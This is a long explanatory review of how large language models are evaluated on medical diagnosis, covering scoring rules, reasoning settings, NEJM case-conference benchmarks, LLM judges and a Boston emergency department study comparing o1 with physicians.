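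The strict rule can also hide progress. On questions with ten independent options, a model whose accuracy on each option rose from 75% to 85% would make 40% fewer mistakes, but its failure rate would fall only from about 94% to 80%. Top-3 accuracy on the 48 vignettes had the opposite problem, because scores were already close to the maximum.

For the same reason, the figures of 60% correct in the 2023 study and under 20% in the 2026 study don't show that chatbots got worse. The lenient figures are easier to compare, and they rose from 72% for ChatGPT to between 81% and 90% for the 21 later models. This comparison is still rough because the studies used different sets of cases and the 2026 team didn't run GPT-3.5 again.

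### The researchers' case for the design

Succi has a good reason to care about the differential even when the final answer is right. He told Hall (2026), in *Large Language Models and Clinical Reasoning*, that a doctor who starts from the wrong list may order 20 extra tests, which delays care and adds cost. In the invented example, the model left out acute glaucoma, an emergency that can also destroy sight. A doctor who relied on that list might not check the patient's eye pressure, so a score of zero isn't absurd.

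But the rule would also give a zero to a model that left out only the jaw disorder. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* accepted only exact matches and acknowledged that this may have undervalued answers close enough to be useful. A score that weighted each omission by how dangerous it was would fit Succi's argument better than either rule he and his colleagues used.

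The study also didn't test any doctors. Rao and colleagues write that clinicians allow for uncertainty while language models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", but they also say they didn't design the study to compare the two. Doctors might fail many of these questions too if a single wrong option meant no marks for the question.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026), Susana Manso García, a Spanish family doctor, praised the study's design and considered its staged cases closer to practice than ordinary multiple-choice tests. She listed possible contamination and the use of medical students as markers among its weaknesses. One student marked each response in 2026, compared with two people in 2023.

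### PrIME-LLM, a score based on area

The 2026 study also introduced PrIME-LLM, a measure that combines a model's accuracy in differential diagnosis, choice of tests, final diagnosis, management and miscellaneous questions. Succi argues that the measure is useful because an ordinary average can hide very poor performance in one of these areas.

The researchers plotted the five accuracies on a radar chart, which has five axes running out from a centre, and joined the points to make a pentagon. The score is the area of that pentagon divided by the area for a model with 100% on every axis. If the accuracies, in order around the chart, are a₁ to a₅, each pair of neighbours forms a triangle with an area of ½ × sin 72° × the product of the two accuracies. The constants cancel, which leaves

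PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

A model with the same accuracy a in all five areas gets a PrIME-LLM score of a². An accuracy of 0.81 becomes 0.66, and 0.90 becomes 0.81. This squaring explains most of why PrIME-LLM separates models more widely than accuracy does, which Rao and colleagues present as an advantage. The models' accuracies ran from 0.81 to 0.90 and their PrIME-LLM scores from 0.64 to 0.78, roughly the spread that squaring would produce. The two measures also ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

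The formula also doesn't always reward balance. A model with an accuracy of 0.9 in three areas and 0.6 in the other two averages 0.78. It scores 0.612 if the two weak areas are next to each other on the chart, and 0.594 if they are apart. A model with 0.78 in every area scores 0.608, slightly less than the first arrangement. The score therefore depends partly on the order of the axes, which has no medical significance. The accuracies for each area are more informative than the combined score.

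### What "reasoning disabled" meant for each model

Rao and colleagues state that they used default settings, turned off web search, and didn't enable reasoning where a setting for it was available. Most of the reasoning models must still have used reasoning, though a reader could easily take the statement to mean that all 21 models answered without it.

*Reasoning*, a guide from the British government's AI Security Institute for people who test models, describes the reasoning settings. The original Grok 4 always reasons and has no setting for it. Reasoning can't be turned off in Gemini's Pro models either, and Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives "high" as the default level for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 reasons at a medium level by default. Gemini 3 Flash also reasons by default, and its reasoning can't be turned off completely, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*. OpenAI's o-series and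 DeepSeek R1 are built to reason before every answer. Only the two newer Claude models required users to turn reasoning on.

| Models in the 2026 study | Reasoning at default settings |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 | None (classed as non-reasoning models in the study) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Opus | Off |
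| GPT-5, Gemini 3.0 Flash | On, but adjustable |
| o1, o1-pro, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Grok 4 | Always on |

Nine of the 21 models probably reasoned during the test, unless the researchers set GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash to their lowest reasoning levels, which the article doesn't mention. Ten others had no reasoning to disable. The decision to disable reasoning clearly made a difference to only two models, both from Anthropic.

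How well the results apply to a reader's own use depends on the model and the features turned on. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro at default settings, the poor results on differentials can't be explained by reasoning being off. Claude 4.5 Opus with extended thinking is a stronger configuration than the one the study tested. The results don't show how any model would perform with web search, since none had it. Leaving search off was reasonable because the cases and their answers are on the manual's website, where a model might have found them.

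The 2026 study can't show how much reasoning helps, either. The reasoning models it tested averaged 0.76 on PrIME-LLM and the others 0.67, but the reasoning models were also generally newer. GPT-4.5, which isn't a reasoning model, finished in the leading group.

*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* provides a closer comparison, using 47 hospital admission records. GPT-4o in Microsoft's Copilot earned full marks for diagnosis on 45% of the records without reasoning and 64% with it. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, earned full marks on 64%, and its ordinary model, V3, on 60%. The seven models tested didn't differ significantly overall, so the benefit of reasoning may be large, small or absent.

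Performance without reasoning matters less for the newest models because, according to UK AISI, nobody can switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable 5 series. Anyone repeating the 2026 study on these models would have to test them with reasoning on.

### Newer and older models in the 2026 study

Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the o1 models beat GPT-4o, the Gemini 3.0 models beat Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, and Grok 4 beat Grok 3. Many of the differences among the top models (Grok 4, GPT-5, GPT-4.5, Claude 4.5 Opus and the two Gemini 3.0 models) weren't statistically significant. The companies' averages didn't differ significantly either, so a model's generation was a better guide to its performance than the company that made it.

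Rao and colleagues conclude that the weakness on differentials persists across model generations, and it was still the weakest area for the newest models they tested. But their strict failure rate is a poor measure of how much the weakness has shrunk, and none of the 21 models is at the frontier in December 2026. The order of difficulty may well hold for later models, but the 80% figure shouldn't be applied to them.

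### One trap case, run twice

An informal test from March 2026 suggests that models can improve on average and still make some of the same mistakes. Peter Farag, an internal medicine physician, wrote a case about a woman with asthma and recent weight gain who starts coughing. At a routine check-up she forgets to mention the cough, learns that she has high blood pressure and is prescribed enalapril. The drug is well known for causing a dry cough, but her cough began before she was prescribed it. Farag asked the models to find the trigger and to ask questions until they were confident.

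*The Cough That Broke 12 LLMs* (Polevikov, 2026) describes how, in September 2025, Farag gave eight models a prompt about a cough. All eight attributed the cough to enalapril, and none asked a question. Six months later, Farag ran the same prompt on 13 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right every time, and a test version of Grok 4.20 was right some of the time. The other 11, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed every time.

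This is a single case that a physician wrote to expose model errors, so it can't give an accuracy rate. Farag's reference answer, silent acid reflux, is also open to dispute, because the few facts in the prompt don't rule out asthma. The error about enalapril is much clearer, because a drug can't cause a cough that began before the patient took it.

Grok, which has several copies of the model debate a case before it replies, seems to have done better when it took longer. Over 40 runs, nearly all its correct answers came when the debate lasted more than 33 seconds. But a reasoning mode wasn't enough by itself, since several of the models that always failed were running in one. ChatGPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5-Plus did worse than the earlier versions that Farag tried in September.

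## The New England Journal of Medicine case conferences as a repeated test

The *New England Journal of Medicine* has published thousands of difficult cases since 1923, and researchers have tested diagnostic software on them since the 1950s. Each generation of language models has scored higher on them than the last. But the studies differ in which cases they used, what information the model was given, how many diagnoses it could list and who marked the answers, so part of the rise may not be due to better models.

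### Real patients, edited into puzzles

The cases come from the clinicopathological conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital, which Richard Cabot introduced. Each article starts with a real patient's history, examination and early test results. An expert, who usually doesn't know the answer, then talks through a differential diagnosis in front of colleagues. The article ends with the later tests and the final diagnosis. Researchers normally give a model only the history, examination and early test results.

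*Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge* (Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 70 conferences from 2021 and 2022. GPT-4 put the final diagnosis first in 27 cases (39%) and included it somewhere in its list in 45 (64%). Its lists averaged nine diagnoses. The article came out in June 2023, three months after GPT-4's release. In a 2022 study, two older diagnostic programs had given useful answers in 58% to 68% of conference cases. GPT-4's 64% falls within that range, although "useful" is a looser standard than the exact diagnosis.

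Two physicians also scored each list on the Bond scale, which other researchers had designed for the older software. The scale has no score of 1.

| Score | The list contains | Final diagnosis | What GPT-4 listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The exact diagnosis | Encephalitis due to Behçet disease | Neuro-Behçet disease |
| 4 | Something very close | *Listeria* infection of the heart muscle | Lyme carditis and other heart infections |
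| 3 | Something related that might have helped | *Erysipelothrix* infection | Other bacterial skin infections |
| 2 | Something related but unlikely to help | Brain inflammation related to amyloid in the blood vessels | Autoimmune encephalitis |
| 0 | Nothing close | A form of dermatomyositis | Valley fever, lupus and others |

The scale does not account for rank, so a correct diagnosis listed ninth still scores a 5. Scoring also requires judgment, and the two physicians gave the same score to only 46 of the 70 lists. A third physician settled the other 24.

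### GPT-4 and o1-preview on the same 70 cases

In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with o1-preview, which OpenAI had released that September. On 143 conferences from 2021 to September 2024, the model's list of diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. The study, which also covers emergency department records, appeared in *Science* in 2026, more than a year after the model's release.

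About half of these cases were new, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's. But the set included the 70 cases used to test GPT-4. On those, o1-preview listed the exact diagnosis or a very close one (a Bond score of 4 or 5) in 62 cases (88.6%), and GPT-4 did so in 51 (72.9%). The 16-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.015). GPT-4's score on these cases falls to 64% if only exact diagnoses count, so comparing that older figure with o1-preview's 88.6% would overstate the progress by nine points.

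Contamination may have helped o1-preview, because its training data ended in October 2023, after the journal had published all 70 cases. Most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, before most of the cases had appeared. Brodeur and colleagues looked for an effect in the full set and found that o1-preview's lists included the correct diagnosis in 87 of 109 cases (79.8%) from before its cutoff and 25 of 34 (73.5%) from after it, which isn't a significant difference. But with only 34 later cases, the 95% interval for the second figure runs from about 57% to 85%, so the comparison could easily miss an advantage of ten points.

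### Microsoft's sequential diagnosis benchmark

In both of those studies the model received a complete write-up. In June 2025 a team at Microsoft turned 304 conferences from 2017 to 2025 into cases that unfold step by step (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, 2025). The model starts with two or three sentences about the patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to one diagnosis, which ends the case. Each test adds to a running bill.

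A second model, the gatekeeper, has the full article and releases a finding only on request. If the real patient never had the test, the gatekeeper generates a made-up result that fits the case, because replying "not available" would hint that the first model was pursuing the wrong diagnosis. Physicians who checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none revealed the diagnosis.

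OpenAI's o3, then two months old, diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly at an average cost of $7,850 in tests and visits. GPT-4o diagnosed 49.3% correctly at $2,745. The 78.6% is not directly comparable with o1-preview's 52%, although both figures count only the model's best answer. The write-up that o1-preview received stops before the decisive test, whereas o3 could order that test and receive the result. In the case of the woman with the headache, a model that suspected giant cell arteritis could request the biopsy of her temple artery.

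Microsoft also recruited 21 doctors, who averaged 19.9% on the newest 56 cases. All were generalists, and the researchers barred them from using search engines and other online sources because the articles are on the internet. The figure measures how well generalists diagnose, without help, cases that they would often refer to a specialist. It is a poor guide to how often a hospital reaches the right diagnosis.

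The same paper introduced MAI-DxO, a system that has one model play a panel of five doctors. One of them argues against the leading diagnosis and another objects to wasteful tests. With MAI-DxO, o3 scored 81.9%, not significantly better than on its own, but the average cost fell to $4,735. Several panels working in parallel reached 85.5%. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered brain imaging and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and solved the case for $795. Across models from several companies, the panel added 11 percentage points on average, so a score on this benchmark depends heavily on how the model is set up.

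### CPC-Bench

Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, collected all 7,102 conferences from October 1923 to February 2025. They used these and the journal's picture quiz to build CPC-Bench, which has 47,648 questions in ten tasks. In four tasks, the model must give a differential diagnosis from the full text, from text in instalments, from text without the normal findings, or from images and tables alone. Three others require a testing plan, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the source of a medical claim, respectively. The last three are multiple-choice questions about the case text, the articles' figures and the picture quiz.

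The instalments show that GPT-4o and the newer o3 were about equally good at guessing from the opening of a case, but o3 made better use of what followed, a difference that a single score would hide. Physicians marked the events in a sample of cases, such as a clinic visit or an admission, and a language model did the same for the rest. The tested models then received up to five instalments of each of 377 cases. After the first instalment, o3 had the final diagnosis in its list in 27% of cases and GPT-4o in 24%. By the fifth, o3 had gained 28 percentage points and GPT-4o 15.

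Removing the normal findings, such as the absence of swollen lymph nodes, lowered top-1 accuracy by only 2 to 3 points. A doctor has to look for these findings, which help rule diseases out.

Models did worse with images. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76% on the text tasks and 67% on the tasks with images, though the comparison is rough because the questions also differed. On the image tasks, Buckley and colleagues' own system, Dr. CaBot, scored 79% in dermatology and 76% on microscope slides, but 58% in cardiology and between 58% and 67% in radiology. When the text already includes a radiologist's description of a scan, a model's score doesn't show that it could have read the scan itself.

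### Dr. CaBot and the undiagnosed patients

Dr. CaBot plays the expert at the conference. For each case, it retrieves two similar past conferences as models of style, searches 1.6 million research abstracts up to 25 times and writes a discussion with citations. It can also produce a narrated slide presentation. Running on o3, it scored 81% on the text tasks, five percentage points more than o3 alone. Much of that lead probably comes from finding sources, since CaBot identified the right paper for 54% of claims, compared with 27% for o3 alone.

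Five physicians compared CaBot's discussions with those of the human experts without knowing which was which. They identified the author correctly in 16 of 62 judgments. Guessing would have given about 31, so they tended to mistake the machine's text for the human's. The judgments aren't independent, though, because they came in pairs, and someone who mislabels one text of a pair will usually mislabel the other. The physicians also rated CaBot's discussions higher for quality, justification, citations and interest to learners. Those ratings reflect how convincing the text was as well as whether it was right.

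For a harder test, the researchers gave CaBot, now running on GPT-5.4, 72 doctors' referral letters to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research programme for people whose illness nobody has been able to identify. In the paper's summary, CaBot found the working diagnosis in 50 cases (69%), but this figure counts any answer in the right broad category. CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 46 cases (64%) and ranked the correct diagnosis first in 35 (49%).

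For 46 of the patients, the reference standard was only a suggestion that the network had made from the records. Among the 26 whose diagnosis the network had established by evaluating them, CaBot named the specific disease or gene for 13. Some letters also already mentioned the diagnosis. In a subset of 26 letters that didn't, CaBot named it in eight (31%), and therefore in 38 of the other 46 (83%). Eight correct suggestions for 26 patients whose own doctors couldn't diagnose them would still be useful, but 31% gives a better idea than 69% of how often CaBot can work out a diagnosis itself.

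### Which scores can be compared

The most recent accuracy figures from full write-ups come from Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. Before studying how doctors' opinions sway a model, they ran each model alone on 61 conferences, 20 times per case. GPT-5 listed the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of runs without reasoning and in up to 82.5% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 70.5% without reasoning, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 76.6% on a low reasoning setting. They used an LLM judge to identify each model's final choice of diagnosis, and are very unlikely to have graded the lists by hand, given the number of runs.

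| Results first out | Model (release) | Cases | What the model saw | Diagnoses listed | Graded by | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 70, from 2021–2022 | Full presentation | 9 on average | Physicians | First 39%, in list 64% |
| 2024 | o1-preview (September 2024) | 143, from 2021–2024 | Full presentation | 7 or 8 in published examples | Physicians | First 52%, in list 78% |
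| June 2025 | o3 (April 2025) | 304, from 2017–2025 | Short summary, then facts on request | 1 | o3 | 79% |
| 2025 | o3 (April 2025) | 377, from 2015–2025 | Up to five instalments | 10 | GPT-4.1 | In list about 55% at the fifth |
| March 2026 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 61, from 2024–2026 | Full presentation | 3 to 7 | Probably an LLM judge | First 58%, in list up to 82.5% |

Only the GPT-4 and o1-preview results can be compared directly, and only on the 70 cases they share. Study design matters a lot, since o3 scored 79% with a single answer and about 55% with ten.

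The table can't show how much better GPT-5 is than o1-preview, because the small difference between their scores comes from different tests. Lopez and colleagues left out 17 of 78 cases, mostly because nobody could have reached the diagnosis from the presentation alone, and this made their test easier. Their shorter lists of diagnoses made it harder, although a longer list doesn't guarantee a better score. *Evaluation of large language models as a diagnostic aid* pooled the answers from four runs on 75 conferences. GPT-4 gave about 15 different diagnoses per case and included the right one in 68% of cases, while GPT-3.5 gave about 30 and included it in 48%.

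None of the models in the table is at the frontier in December 2026. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, tested a newer one, GPT-5.6 Sol, on conference cases in October, and it ranked first of eight. But they scored the quality and safety of written second opinions instead of counting correct diagnoses, so their results can't be added to the table.

The journal's steady supply of new cases should help researchers avoid contamination when they repeat the test, but the supply is small. Lopez and colleagues found 61 usable cases in 25 months, or about 30 a year. If a model solved 24 of 30, its score would be 80%, with a 95% interval from about 63% to 91%. Researchers who want a larger set have to include older cases. Buckley and colleagues, Nori and colleagues, and Lopez and colleagues all compared older cases with newer ones and found no consistent sign of memorisation. That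 is reassuring, but with so few new cases it can't rule out a modest effect.

### How a language model grades a differential

An LLM judge receives the reference diagnosis, the model's answer and a scoring guide, and sometimes the whole case. It returns a score, often with a short justification. Microsoft used o3 as its judge and a scale from 1 to 5. An answer earns a 4 if it identifies the core disease but misses a detail that would hardly affect treatment, and a 3 if it gets the general category right but contains a serious error, such as the wrong cause. Scores of 4 and 5 count as correct.

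For the woman with the headache, "temporal arteritis" would earn a 5 and "vasculitis" probably a 3. A more lenient judge might give "vasculitis" a 4, and the answer would then count as right instead of wrong.

Microsoft's physicians checked 112 of their judge's verdicts and disagreed with five, usually because the judge had been too strict. The judge for CPC-Bench, GPT-4.1, matched physicians' verdicts on 86% of 1,467 lists. The direction of the errors also matters. If physicians would accept 60 lists out of 100, a judge that disagrees with them on 14 could accept anywhere from 46 to 74, depending on whether its errors are too strict or too lenient.

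| | Good lists rejected | Bad lists accepted | Agreement with physicians | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 12 | 2 | 86% | 60 − 12 + 2 = 50% |
| Lenient judge | 2 | 12 | 86% | 60 − 2 + 12 = 70% |

A team that switched from the strict judge to the lenient one would report a 20-point improvement for a model that hadn't changed.

### GRAND-ROUNDS

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (September 2026), Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues measured how far real judges differ. They assembled GRAND-ROUNDS, a set of 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. They then had other models grade the same answers by the same rubrics. The results for the conference cases, on the Bond scale, were as follows:

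| Grader | Mean score given | Within one point of physicians | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 88% | 92% (with one another) | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 87% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 83% | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 74% | 0.56 |

The physicians and Claude graded the same answers, so the 17-point gap between their scores comes entirely from the grading. That gap is about as large as the 16-point gain from GPT-4 to o1-preview, though the gap is in mean scores and the gain is in the share of good lists. If physicians had graded an old model and Claude a better new one, the difference in grading could have hidden the improvement.

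No fixed correction would solve this, because the judges' strictness depends on the task. Claude gave the lowest scores of the three on the conference cases, but on emergency department records it gave higher scores than the physicians did (82% against 78%). On six diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric, Gemini agreed with physicians on 68% of answers, GPT-5 on 30% and Claude on 28%. The researchers found no systematic tendency for judges to favour their own answers.

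Counting scores within one point of each other as agreement is generous. At least three-quarters of GPT-4's lists in the 2023 study scored 3 or more, so a judge that gave every list a 4 without reading it would have been within one point of the physicians at least 75% of the time. Weighted kappa corrects for this by giving 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it counts large disagreements more heavily. By this measure, GPT-5 agreed with the physicians almost as closely as they agreed with one another. A single judge may therefore rank models sensibly even when its percentages are too low.

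The team's remedy was to train PrecepTron, a smaller open model, on a few dozen or fewer physician-scored cases for each task. On the conference cases, its scores were within one point of the physicians' for 92% of answers, which is as often as the physicians' scores were within one point of each other's. It learns a particular panel's standards, including any biases, so its scores can be compared fairly with that panel's earlier ones. It also runs on a hospital's own computers, so no company can withdraw it. Microsoft's benchmark uses OpenAI's o3 as its judge, and once OpenAI retires o3, most researchers who test a newer model on the benchmark will need a different judge.

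### Rare cases and ordinary patients

PrecepTron also made it practical to grade thousands of answers to unfinished cases. The GRAND-ROUNDS team showed GPT-5 the opening words of 50 conferences that were too recent to be in its training data. A typical presentation has about 1,080 words. When GPT-5 had seen roughly the first 40 words or fewer, its list of ten possible diagnoses included the correct one in 42% of cases and ranked it first in 12%.

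One prompt was only the words "A 19-year-old woman was admitted to this". GPT-5's first suggestion was the correct diagnosis, anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis, a rare autoimmune inflammation of the brain. PrecepTron, the judge, wrongly marked some other answers as correct. For example, it gave full marks to a list of thyroid and heart-rhythm disorders for a patient who had an abnormal passage between her esophagus and the sac around her heart.

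Nothing in those seven words points to the brain. The researchers suggest that models match a few details to a typical patient, and GPT-5 probably also benefited from the journal's taste for unusual diseases. That would help with puzzles and mislead in a clinic, as Bayes' rule shows:

odds of the rare disease after the findings = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a patient's findings are ten times as likely with a rare disease as with a common one. If the two diseases appear equally often in the journal, the odds are 10 to 1 for the rare disease, a probability of 91%. If the common disease is 500 times as frequent in a clinic, the odds are 10 to 500, a probability of 2%. A model that always named the rare disease for these findings would usually be right on the journal's cases and almost always wrong in the clinic.

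Researchers also can't use the conferences to measure how often a model raises a false alarm, because Microsoft's 304 cases include no healthy patients. The conferences are better evidence of how a model performs on patients who have a puzzling illness and a thorough work-up, and whose doctor is looking for a diagnosis that others have missed.

Models have so far done worse on unedited cases. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (November 2026) used real emergency visits for chest pain and made models request evidence at a cost. The best of ten open-weight models was right in about half of the cases, and every model missed at least a quarter of the diagnoses that needed urgent treatment. Part of the gap is due to the choice of models, because open-weight models perform worse than frontier models.

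Newer and stronger models also skip steps that doctors complete before a case conference. *KlinikeBench* (September 2026) required a model to ask the necessary questions and use the required tools as well as name the disease. Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7% of cases correctly but completed the whole task in only 29.4%. GPT-6 Astra diagnosed 87.4% correctly and completed the whole task in 24.3%.

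## Emergency department records in Boston

Most people who go to hospital have more common illnesses than the patients in the journal's conferences, and their records haven't been edited to make a puzzle. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) also tested OpenAI's o1 on patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. Using the notes made on arrival, o1 listed the right diagnosis or a very close one for 67% of 76 patients. Two doctors who read the same notes did so for 55% and 50%.

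This experiment used the full version of o1, whereas the conference cases and the paper's other experiments used o1-preview. Some news reports confused the two. *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* (Angelo, 2026) and Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* both credited o1-preview with outdoing the doctors on the emergency cases.

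### Three stages of a hospital visit

The researchers randomly selected 80 patients who had been admitted from the emergency department to a general medical ward or the medical intensive care unit during a two-week period. One record could not be retrieved, and the journal article covers 76 of the remaining 79 patients. Because the sample included only admitted patients, the experiment can't show how often the model would raise a false alarm about someone who could have gone home.

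For each patient, the team took text from the record at three stages.

| Stage | Main contents |
|---|---|
| Triage, on arrival | Age, sex, main complaint, vital signs, and the nurse's note, urgency rating and presumptive diagnosis |
| After the emergency doctor's evaluation | History, examination, laboratory results, imaging reports and the doctor's reasoning |
| Admission to the ward or intensive care | The admitting team's history, examination, assessment and plan |

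Adam Rodman, a senior author, said in Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026), "We didn't preprocess the data at all." The team chose which parts of the record to use but did not change the wording.

Records from the later stages contain the treating doctors' opinions. For the woman with the headache, the triage text might be two lines about her pain and her brief loss of sight. By admission, the record would probably include a phrase such as "likely giant cell arteritis, start steroids", and a model could score well by repeating it. Triage is therefore the best test of the three stages, although the triage text also included the nurse's guess.

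At each stage, o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians in internal medicine (fully qualified senior doctors) each listed up to five diagnoses. Rodman and his colleague Zahir Kanjee had read each patient's entire record, including later visits, and agreed on a final diagnosis as the reference standard. They graded the lists on the Bond scale, counting a score of 4 or 5 (an exact or very close diagnosis) as a success.

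To hide who had written each list, the researchers extracted the diagnoses and had a language model spell out the abbreviations. An emergency physician compared 100 of the rewritten lists with the originals and found one error, according to the preprint by Brodeur and colleagues. The blinding mostly worked, since one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. But the first grader correctly identified the source of about 15% of all the lists, so nearly all of this grader's guesses were right. A bias for or against the model could have affected some of this grader's scores. The two graders initially gave the same score to 54% of the lists and settled the rest by discussion.

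### Results at each stage

The table shows how many of the 76 patients had an exact or very close diagnosis on each list.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| After the emergency doctor's evaluation | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

Overall, o1 also did better than GPT-4o. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission. They write that the gap was widest at triage, but it was about as wide at the second stage. o1 led Physician 1 by nine patients at triage and eight at the second stage, and it led Physician 2 by 13 and then 15. Its lead shrank at admission, when the admitting team's assessment was available to the models and physicians alike.

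Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one of the patients, who had a blood clot in the lungs and improved, then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication wasn't working, but the model correctly suggested that the explanation might be the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart.

### What pairing the same patients adds

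By the Wilson formula, o1's 51 successes out of 76 give a 95% interval of about 56% to 77%, and Physician 1's 42 give about 44% to 66%. The intervals overlap, but this doesn't settle whether o1 was better, because both read the records of the same patients. Only the patients whom one diagnosed correctly and the other missed help show which was better.

At triage, o1 was right about nine more patients than Physician 1 was. Two invented patterns, both consistent with the published totals, show how much the number of disagreements between o1 and the physician matters.

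| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 41 | 32 |
| Only o1 right | 10 | 19 |
| Only Physician 1 right | 1 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 24 | 15 |
| Probability of so uneven a split if they were equally good | 1% | 14% |

The first pattern would be good evidence that o1 was better than Physician 1, and the second would be weak evidence. The researchers tested for significance with mixed-effects regression, which is suited to repeated measurements on the same patients.

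Neither the interval nor the pairing accounts for which doctors were chosen. Physician 1 beat Physician 2 by four to seven patients at every stage, so comparing o1 with two other doctors could have given a noticeably different result. The results are better evidence of o1's accuracy on this hospital's patients than of how it ranks among doctors.

### The paper's other experiments

Apart from the conferences, the paper's other experiments gave o1-preview short written cases from earlier studies.

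| Task | Cases | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the reasoning in writing (perfect scores) | 20 | 78 of 80 | 47 of 80 | Attendings 28 of 80, residents 16 of 72 |
| Deciding what to do next for the patient (median score) | 5 | 89% | 42% | 34% |
| Diagnosing unpublished cases (median score) | 6 | 97% | 92% | 74% |

The differences in the first two rows are significant, but those in the third are not. The third row covers only six cases, and the estimated lead over physicians was 20 points, with an interval from just below zero to 41. Those six cases have never been public, so contamination is unlikely to explain the high score.

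In the cases from the first row, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of the conditions that a doctor must not miss at triage, which was not significantly more than GPT-4 or the physicians did.

In five further cases, the task was to estimate the probability of a disease before and after a test. In one heart case, the correct probability after a positive result was between 2% and 11%. The median answer was 10.9% for o1-preview and about 70% for both GPT-4 and 553 clinicians. But o1-preview did worse than the clinicians on a urinary tract infection case. The correct probability after a positive test was at most 8.3%, and the median answer was 90% for o1-preview and 80% for the clinicians.

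### From preprint to journal

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and the full o1 on 5 December. The first version of the preprint appeared that December, without the emergency patients. The team added them in the second version, on 2 June 2025, the day it submitted the paper to *Science*. The journal accepted the paper on 23 February 2026 and published it on 30 April, more than 19 months after o1-preview's release. The evaluation lag was nearly 17 months, counting from the release of o1, the newest model in the study. By the time the paper was published, OpenAI had released o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

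The emergency results appeared in the preprint about six months after o1 came out, and in the journal 11 months after that. Between the two versions, the number of patients fell from 79 to 76 and the percentages shifted slightly. The claims also became more modest, with "superhuman" removed from the title and abstract.

Other researchers can't run a newer model on the same patients, because privacy rules prevent the hospital from releasing the records. The team has turned to other questions. Rodman said in June that "we've largely moved on", and that the most obvious use of the models is to catch doctors' errors before they happen (Narang, *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, 2026). The GRAND-ROUNDS study, by some of the same researchers, used newer models on emergency department records only as judges, so it doesn't show how well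 those models would diagnose the patients.

In *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, the test on emergency visits for chest pain, the models' reasoning failures came from letting a single test value decide the diagnosis and giving too little weight to the patient's history and to changes over time. These results can't show whether newer models are better or worse than o1 on records like Boston's, because the patients, the scoring and the way the models obtained information all differed.

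### Objections and the authors' replies

Kristen Panthagani, an emergency medicine resident, objected to headlines saying that AI had beaten emergency doctors. In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, a post in her newsletter, youcanknowthings, she points out that the study tested only two physicians and that neither practised emergency medicine. Internists like these two have less practice than emergency doctors at listing possible diagnoses from a few lines of triage notes. NPR and TechCrunch later changed their headlines.

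The results fit her objection, because the internists came closest to o1 at admission, the stage they know best. But the text also contained the most useful information at that stage, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that emergency doctors would have matched the model at triage.

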